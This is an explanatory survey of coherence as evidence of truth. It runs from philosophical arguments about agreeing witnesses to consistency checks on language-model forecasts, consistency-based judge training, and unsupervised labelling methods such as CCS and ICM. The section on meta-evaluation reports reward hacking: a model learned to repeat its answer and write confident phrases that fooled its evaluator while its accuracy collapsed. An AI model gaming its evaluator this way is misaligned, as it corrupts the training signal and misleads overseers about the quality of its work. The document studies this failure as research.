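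The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known argument for a link between coherence and truth in 1946, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Even if each witness deserves little trust, their agreement is evidence of truth, because there are so many false stories they could have told that several witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one. Under the formula for agreeing sources, if each of two witnesses tells the truth only 10% of the time, and there are a thousand equally likely false stories, a story they both tell is true 92.5% of the time.

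Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must be independent, since otherwise liars could agree on a false story, and each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, rejected the second condition in 1985. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth as the only available explanation, however little credibility each report has on its own.

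Michael Huemer in 1997, and then Olsson in a more general form, proved that if independence has its usual meaning, BonJour was wrong to think agreement can make individually worthless reports credible. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, and a worthless report has a ratio of 1, so two of them together still have a ratio of 1. Suppose two witnesses each pick at random from 1,001 stories, one of them true. They will rarely agree, and when they do, the shared story is true one time in 1,001, just as it was before they spoke. Their agreement is surprising, but surprise alone doesn't favour the truth, because a match on the true story is no more likely than a match on any particular false one.

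Agreement can make a claim probable even if each source is only slightly credible, but it may take many sources. For a yes/no claim with even odds, four independent sources that are each 70% accurate must agree to bring the probability above 95%. If each is 51% accurate, it takes 74. Lewis hoped that coherence could make memories practically certain without anyone having to say how reliable memory is. Olsson and Shogenji concluded in *Can we trust our memories?* that this would depend on the principle of indifference, a contested rule that assigns equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart.

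Later results are a stronger challenge to coherence as evidence of truth, because they apply even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. They address whether a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. The answer depends partly on how we measure coherence, and each simple measure has awkward cases. One measure, overlap, is the probability that all the reports are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Olsson imagines a die roll where two witnesses both say it was a one, which gives an overlap of 1. If instead 99 witnesses say it was a one and a hundredth says it was a one or a two, the overlap is only 0.5, though this is clearly better evidence for a one. Another measure, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the reports are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. It gives very high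 scores to agreement on unlikely claims. Two witnesses who agree that a dog died of witchcraft score higher than two who blame cancer and pneumonia, but their story is less likely to be true.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence always gives the more probable set of claims the higher score. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, outlines both proofs. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of three-claim sets in which one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more likely if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say the same thing and varies the prior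 probability of their claim. It rules out every measure that is sensitive to that probability.

A training method that ranks questions by how much the answers agree can also rank a less reliable answer above a more reliable one. Suppose three independent sources, each 70% accurate, all give the same answer to a yes/no question. They are right 92.7% of the time. If the question instead has ten equally likely wrong answers and only two of the three sources agree, their shared answer is right 94.4% of the time.

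Some defenders of coherence accept the theorems but argue for a weaker link. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the measures in the literature, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Coherence would then be a useful rule of thumb, which may be enough for a training signal if the exceptions are not concentrated in the cases that matter. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that, on some measures, greater coherence makes it more likely that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case, though Schubert later proved that no measure does this in general.

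Others question the assumptions. Huemer came to reject the 1997 proof and proposed calling a report worthless alone if, without the other report, it leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Two such reports together can then raise that probability. But the first report is still worth something by the usual definition, as Lewis requires, because before we know about the second report, there is some chance that the second will agree and raise the probability, and no chance that its absence will lower it. William Roche suggests that BonJour only meant that each report leaves its claim at 50%. But a report that lifts an unlikely claim to 50% is quite good evidence, so this doesn't refute Lewis's condition either. Other critics want to hold more things equal when comparing two sets of reports. The encyclopedia entry warns that holding enough things equal makes coherence a sign of truth by definition.

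A more radical reply is that probability is the wrong tool. Paul Thagard treats coherence as a matter of which claims explain which others, and Ted Poston argues that the proof against BonJour doesn't apply to such a theory. Thagard's theory still gives observations some acceptability of their own, so it doesn't derive justification from coherence alone.

The case for using incoherence as a warning is stronger. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues that for any forecast whose probabilities contradict each other, there is a coherent forecast that scores better whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, when the two should add up to 1. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.8 and 0.2. If we score each forecast by the sum of its squared errors, so that lower is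 better, the original gets 0.10 if the claim is true and 1.30 if it is false, while the corrected one gets 0.08 and 1.28. The correction improves the score by only 0.02, whether the forecaster was nearly right or badly wrong. A forecaster who gave a false claim 0.95 and its negation 0.05 would be coherent but would score about 1.8, worse than either forecast above.

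## Tests of logical consistency

A logical test can give a pass or fail result, or a number that grows with the size of the contradiction. The number is more useful in training. These are the main tests, with a simple way to score each.

| Test | Answers that fail it | Rule | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 that it will rain, 0.55 that it won't | The two add up to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 (0.15) |
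| Reversed comparison | "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" | At most one is true | 1 for each such pair |
| Transitivity | A is better than B, B than C, and C than A | Comparisons can't form a loop | Number of loops |
| Implication | 0.40 that a candidate wins by at least 5 points, 0.35 by at least 1 point | A claim can't be more probable than something it implies | Size of the excess (0.05) |
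| Two numerical answers | "The answer is 46" and "The answer is 52", both marked correct | At most one is true | 1 for each such pair |
| Conditional probability | P(A) = 0.5, P(B given A) = 0.4, P(A and B) = 0.3 | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Size of the gap (0.10) |

Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, but the rules for comparisons and numerical answers are looser. Two options in a comparison may be equally good, and two different answers to a numerical question, such as 46 and 52, may both be wrong. Researchers who label a dataset without an answer key use several of these rules to discard impossible combinations of labels.

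A failed test proves that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, and a passed test proves nothing about any single answer. For probability forecasts, "wrong" means different from the true probability, since one dry day doesn't refute a 60% forecast of rain.

### Scoring a forecast by betting against it

The simple scores have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a loop of comparisons is worse than a gap of 0.10 between probabilities. Betting provides a unit for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the forecast. If the forecasts are 0.60 for rain and 0.55 for no rain, a bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for 1.15, pay out 1 on the winning ticket, and keep 0.15 whether or not it rains. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is possible exactly when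 no probability distribution fits the forecasts.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the largest guaranteed gain as a penalty when testing or training language models. The gain is measured per unit staked. The bettor trades two tickets on the rain forecasts, so they score 0.075. Linear programming can find the best set of bets using only the model's answers and the logical relations between the events. De Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so forecasts that score zero also pass any other test of the probability rules on the same answers. Hess and Levine instead measure the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, and show that the squared gap in the negation test is a special case. For the rain forecasts, the squared gap is 0.15², or 0.0225.

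Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.90 and no rain 0.10. No bettor can guarantee a profit against these forecasts, but if it stays dry, their squared errors add up to 1.62, compared with 0.56 for the contradictory pair. No consistency test can detect such an error, so Andrews offers the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

Similar theorems cover preferences. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on apples and loaves. When apples cost 2 and loaves 1, it buys four apples and two loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys two apples and four loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8, so the model's choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The economist Sydney Afriat's index measures how far the budgets in these comparisons must shrink to remove the contradiction. Here it is 20%, so the penalty would be 0.2. The index does not measure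 whether the model's preferences are sensible.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested models on questions whose answers people can't check. Their clearest example uses Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human and gives each position a value between −1 and 1. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's values changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two equivalent positions get very different values, a beginner can see that at least one value is wrong without knowing the right one.

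These errors became rarer but didn't disappear as the engine got stronger. Eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation tests, down from 52.6% for GPT-3.5. On Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), the rate fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. They suggest that complicated checks may continue to reveal errors as models improve. Part of the difference between the two tests comes from the scoring. For Bayes' rule they took the square root of the gap, so a gap above 0.04 counted as strong, compared with 0.2 for negation.

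They then tried to make the models more consistent by prompting. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve. This matters for training because training can only reward a limited set of checks.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

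Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared consistency with accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They gave forecasters built on eight language models sets of related questions about events in 2024, some from prediction markets and some written from news articles. They scored each set of forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against them in a market where the same pricing error loses more money near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation score 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10.

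They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly each check's violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
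|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And plus or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
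| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

Combining all ten checks gave correlations with forecasting skill of 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, gave correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so the consistency checks predicted forecasting skill only slightly better. Paleka and colleagues accept that some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

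A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, the most obvious one. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations on the news questions, and two of them had the highest on the market questions. These three may be more informative because a forecaster can't satisfy them by hedging, although with so few forecasters the pattern could be chance.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs in both datasets, where the threshold for failure was a total of 1.1. Results for newer models depend on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets reliably. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news, and its forecasts for an event and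 its complement had an average squared gap of 0.047, equivalent to a total that misses 1 by about 0.22. The forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models a harder test, the law of total probability. In one item, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model has to give the probability of closure, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. Each question goes to the model in a separate call. The correct figures are a 25.8% chance that the source is careful, and an 11.4% or 37.4% chance of closure depending on whether it is. The overall chance must therefore be

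0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

All seven models passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible states add up to 1. On the harder test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figure implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over wordings would not remove them. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more consistent.

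Because Potash generated the items from known probabilities, the test could also measure the error of each answer. These errors are more relevant to training than a comparison between forecasters, because a training signal has to separate good answers from bad ones within a single model. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, and the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When Gemini's two routes to an answer nearly agreed, its typical error was like answering 60% when the truth was 50%, compared with answering 84% when the routes differed widely. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

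The test still couldn't show which answer to correct. When the routes differed widely, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Making forecasts more consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts consistent improves them, as one might expect if inconsistent forecasts tend to be inaccurate. They generated related questions and replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the consistent set that a bettor would use against them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

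The theorem that correcting an incoherent forecast always improves its score applies to the total score for the whole set of questions, so a single forecast can still get worse. For example, correcting forecasts of 0.60 for rain and 0.55 for no rain gives 0.525 and 0.475. If it rains, the squared error of the rain forecast rises from 0.16 to about 0.23, while that of the no-rain forecast falls by slightly more.

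Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the forecasts. It reads the forecasts for a group of related questions and the reasoning behind each forecast. Its training loss is the sum of the Brier score, penalties for inconsistency, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. They compared it with simpler methods on questions published after the models' training data ended.

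| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did worst on accuracy, and one was less accurate than the original forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the reconciler, its gain fell to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from the evidence in that reasoning. The reconciler also trained on the outcomes of real events, which are gold labels, so its results support consistency penalties as a supplement to gold labels but don't show that the penalties work without them.

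Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the reward didn't include consistency.

### A reward built from separate judgements

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, used a logical test as a reward, with no outcomes or answer key. A judge model decides whether a conversation breaks any rule in a set of 57, simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. Breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, so the judge's verdict on the whole set should match the strictest verdict it gives when it sees each rule alone.

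A judge's overall verdict often contradicted its verdicts on individual rules. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules. Across six judges, the rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. These contradictions appeared when Liao and colleagues asked about each rule in a separate call. When a judge listed its verdict on every rule in the same response as its overall verdict, the two almost always agreed.

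They then trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO. Before training, a frozen copy of the model judged each rule separately, twice per conversation. The reward for a verdict on the whole set of rules is the estimated probability that the verdict matches the strictest of these separate judgements. Suppose the copy flagged each of three rules in one of its two attempts and never flagged the others. If the judgements are independent, the chance that at least one rule is flagged is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A verdict of "violation" would get a reward of 0.875, and "no violation" would get 0.125.

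On conversations not used in training, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. A model could lower this rate by changing its judgements of single rules to fit its overall verdict, so Liao and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its judgements on single rules. It also kept using all three verdicts (yes, no and unsure) instead of settling on one.

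The results include no accuracy figures for these verdicts, because the Model Spec has no answer key. The separate judgements may not be more accurate than the overall verdict. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of rules when it sees them alone, and these errors are independent. If a conversation breaks no rules, 57 separate calls will produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time, and the reward would teach the judge to repeat it. Liao and colleagues say that training the separate judgements to match the overall verdict would be equally valid. Lawyers often read a rule in light of the rules around it, so a change of verdict isn't always a mistake. The logical test detects the disagreement, but the researchers chose to trust the separate judgements. As in CANON, the frozen copy serves as a reference model.

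### Asking a model whether reasoning is consistent

All the tests so far compute a contradiction from several answers. Asking a model to judge a single answer takes less compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) calls this approach RLME. An evaluator model reads a solution and a general question about it, and the reward is the log-probability that the evaluator gives to the desired reply. The abstract gives "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" as an example question, but the main experiments used "Is the answer correct?"

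Qwen3-4B-Base, acting as its own evaluator, at first improved from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and kept pace with a model trained on gold labels. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, a failure known as reward hacking. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to write phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator accepted them. Averaging the judgments of four different evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the gold answer on 10% of the problems did, and 1% was nearly as good.

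Rentschler and Roberts came closer to a test of logic in an experiment that put the correct answer in the prompt during training and a random answer in the prompt at test time. Models rewarded for correct answers learned to write reasoning that justified whatever answer they saw. Another model was rewarded when the evaluator agreed that its solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. It mostly ignored the random answer and got more than 80% of the problems right. Rewarding logical reasoning can therefore teach a model something that rewarding correct final answers does not.

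A computed test is harder to fool in this way, because confident wording can't change the fact that 0.60 and 0.55 don't add up to 1. However, always answering 50% satisfies many of the checks. Most computed tests also need a model to prepare the questions. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the negated and combined questions and then to check them, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to write theirs. If a supposed negation isn't an exact one, the test will penalize two correct answers.

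### Should language models be coherent at all?

Some researchers doubt that standards of rationality, which philosophers developed for people, apply to language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish between being irrational, like a person whose contradictory beliefs violate these standards, and being arational, like a toaster, to which the standards don't apply.

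Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so an internal state that helps with prediction is not defective even if what it represents is false. For example, a pretrained model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet in one way and an astronomy textbook in another is predicting both texts well. They conclude that a model with only this training may have no beliefs, in which case coherence norms would not apply to it. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. They therefore think coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others.

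Andrews notes that others, including Tan and colleagues (2025), question whether theories of rational choice are the right foundation for language models. The choice of rules within these theories matters too, because the strictest set forbids preferring known risks to unknown ones, and some people might want that preference in a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews also suggests testing a model within one fixed role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing another character.

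This dispute has little effect on tests of factual claims. If a model answers yes to a claim and to its negation, one of those answers is false whether or not the model believes anything. The dispute matters more for tests of preferences. A model that prefers each of two baskets to the other hasn't necessarily made a false statement, so penalizing the inconsistency needs some other justification, such as the risk that someone will exploit the model.

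## Labelling a dataset by coherence

A developer can combine logical rules with a model's own predictions to label a whole dataset that has no answer key, then fine-tune the model on those labels. These methods look for the set of labels that fits together best. Researchers call them unsupervised elicitation because they use no gold labels and try to bring out what the model already learned in pretraining.

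### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that turns the model's activations into a probability. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. CCS does not use the model's written answers.

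Given the question "Are cats mammals?", CCS writes the question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations at the end of each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, which is no use. CCS therefore subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions in the dataset from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, training looks for the probe with the lowest average loss:

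L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the squared gap in the negation test, and the second is small only when the probe assigns at least one version a low probability of being true.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
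| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would score perfectly, just as a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check. Without the consistency term, a probe that gave 0 to everything would also score perfectly.

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes". Platanios and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they estimated error rates from agreement. Burns and colleagues report whichever labelling is more accurate on the test set, which uses a little information from the gold labels. They suggest that conjunctions could resolve the ambiguity in principle, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. A probe with true and false swapped would instead rate "A and B" as true whenever it rated either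 part as true.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the data. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Taking each model's more probable answer gave 67.2%, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers were "Yes". A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

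CCS was most useful when a prompt misled the model. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA imitated the wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, using the same model's activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

### Internal coherence maximisation

CCS checks each answer only against its own negation, and many features of a text besides truth can pass that test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second requirement, that the labels on different questions should predict one another. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model that has had no further training and turns every task into claims to label as true or false, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct".

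The second requirement is mutual predictability. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To compute one term, ICM puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. If the labels follow one concept that the model learned in pretraining, such as whether the arithmetic is right, each label is easy to predict from the others, while random labels are hard to predict.

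Labels that are all "True" are also very easy to predict, so ICM needs logical rules as well. It uses the rules for conflicting numerical answers and for reversed comparisons. If I(D) is the number of contradictions in the set, the overall score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow. With α at 50, the penalty for a contradiction is relatively small. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 50 × ln(0.53/0.50) ≈ 2.9 points to U, enough to offset a contradiction. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, and why they added a separate step to repair them.

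Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step. It labels eight random examples at random and then repeats this loop:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with labelled ones are 100 times as likely to come up.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
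3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by d points, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, a technique borrowed from simulated annealing. Every log-probability is zero or less, so a new label's own term never raises the score. A label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 50 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5.3 points. Unless it makes the other labels easier to predict by at least that much, the search keeps it 59% of the time on the first step but only about 2% of the time on the thousandth. The search can therefore accept some labels that lower the score early on, and it can revise its first labels later. When Wen and colleagues started it with eight labels that were all wrong, accuracy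 on one task dropped only moderately.

The resulting labels are pseudo-labels. Wen and colleagues either fine-tuned the model on them or put as many as would fit into its prompt.

### Results of ICM

The four main tasks all have two possible labels, so random guessing gets about 50%. In the first, the model judges solutions to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. In the second, it judges answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the third, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset. In the fourth, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task Wen and colleagues chose because models are much better at it than people. The team used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other tasks.

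| Accuracy (%) | Maths | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no examples | 48 | 60 | 50 | about 65 |
| CCS, best layer | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Gold labels (human labels for Alpaca) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. The Alpaca training labels came from one person per example, while the test labels were the majority view of four people, so the human training labels did not set an upper limit on accuracy. On the blog task, five hired annotators were right only 60% of the time.

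ICM's labels also worked better than gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own concept of a correct answer.

ICM did no better than chance when the labels depended on a concept that was not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by building a dataset of paired poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun was always labelled better, and telling the model only to pick the better poem.

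They also used ICM to train a chat assistant. ICM labelled which response was more "helpful, harmless, and honest" in 6,000 pairs. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels and used it to label the rest of nearly 400,000 pairs. They then trained a final reward model on the whole set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's own human labels for the same data. Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the other, but the judge was also a reward model, the one used to train the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants did far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one.

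Stronger models and more human labels reduced ICM's advantage. A later version of the paper compares reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. For both, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat 512 human labels. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead with Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap was widest on two hard parts of RewardBench, where most reward models scored close to chance but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

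### Which parts of ICM matter

Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. When they removed the logical rules, accuracy dropped moderately on TruthfulQA, and on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every example the same label. They conclude that the rules mainly prevent such failures.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this with simpler methods that contain only some of ICM's parts. None of these methods optimises mutual predictability directly. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many gold-labelled examples. If those prompts score 50% and 70%, a method that scores 60% closes half the gap.

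The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random, half true and half false. It closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of text to expect and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within one point of a prompt with several gold-labelled ones. On the maths task, random labels reached at most about 61%, while gold labels reached about 68%.

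The second method, bootstrapping, has the model make predictions without examples, uses those predictions as examples in the next prompt, and repeats this once or twice. Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with the logical rules. If a problem has several candidate solutions, they mark as correct the one the model is most confident in and any others with the same final answer, and mark the rest as wrong. Together, these steps closed 83–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. Using only the most confident predictions as examples, which they had thought might be one of ICM's strengths, added little.

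These results weaken the case for ICM's elaborate search, but they don't show that mutual predictability is unimportant. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, bootstrapping also tends to raise it, because the model picks each new label based on earlier ones. Wen and colleagues' version of ICM for large datasets is also close to bootstrapping. It starts from the model's first guesses, fine-tunes on all but one part of the data, relabels the part left out, and resolves contradictions by keeping the most confident label.

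In the comments on *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post that announced ICM, the ablation team's mentor at first found the combination of consistency and mutual predictability very interesting, but the ablation later left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, also thought that logical consistency and the words that name the task, such as "truthfulness", mattered much more. When that commenter ran the method on a set of moral dilemmas, the labels separated restraint and self-care from duty and risk-taking. This split is coherent but doesn't show which choice is right.

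### Leaked labels and failed replications

Part of the result on TruthfulQA comes from the gold labels. For maths, the logical rule depends only on whether two final answers match. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues counted two answers to a question as consistent if the two had the same label and the same gold label, or if they differed in both.

Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The dataset's four wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forces the model to call all four true or all four false, so if it is sure that one is wrong, it must also label the other three correctly. Labelling all four as true also looks implausible from the start, because only one city can be the biggest. A fair rule would require only that at most one is true.

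Wen and colleagues worried that their results were "too good to be true", so they repeated the experiments on other datasets, reran the algorithm on data without labels, and had one co-author replicate the results independently. Removing the labels wouldn't have caught this leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together. The leak doesn't affect the other three tasks, but it makes the 90.9% on TruthfulQA a poor measure of what a label-free method can do.

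Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM on two tasks where the rules are honest. Using Wen and colleagues' published code, they got Alpaca labels that reached about 75% accuracy but fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. They would have needed gold labels to find either peak and stop there. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those in their paper, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei also ran ICM on three benchmarks of moral judgement in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

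ICM also took a lot of computation. Each step recomputes the probability of every label found so far, so the computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 passes through the model, which took Shrivastava and colleagues hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

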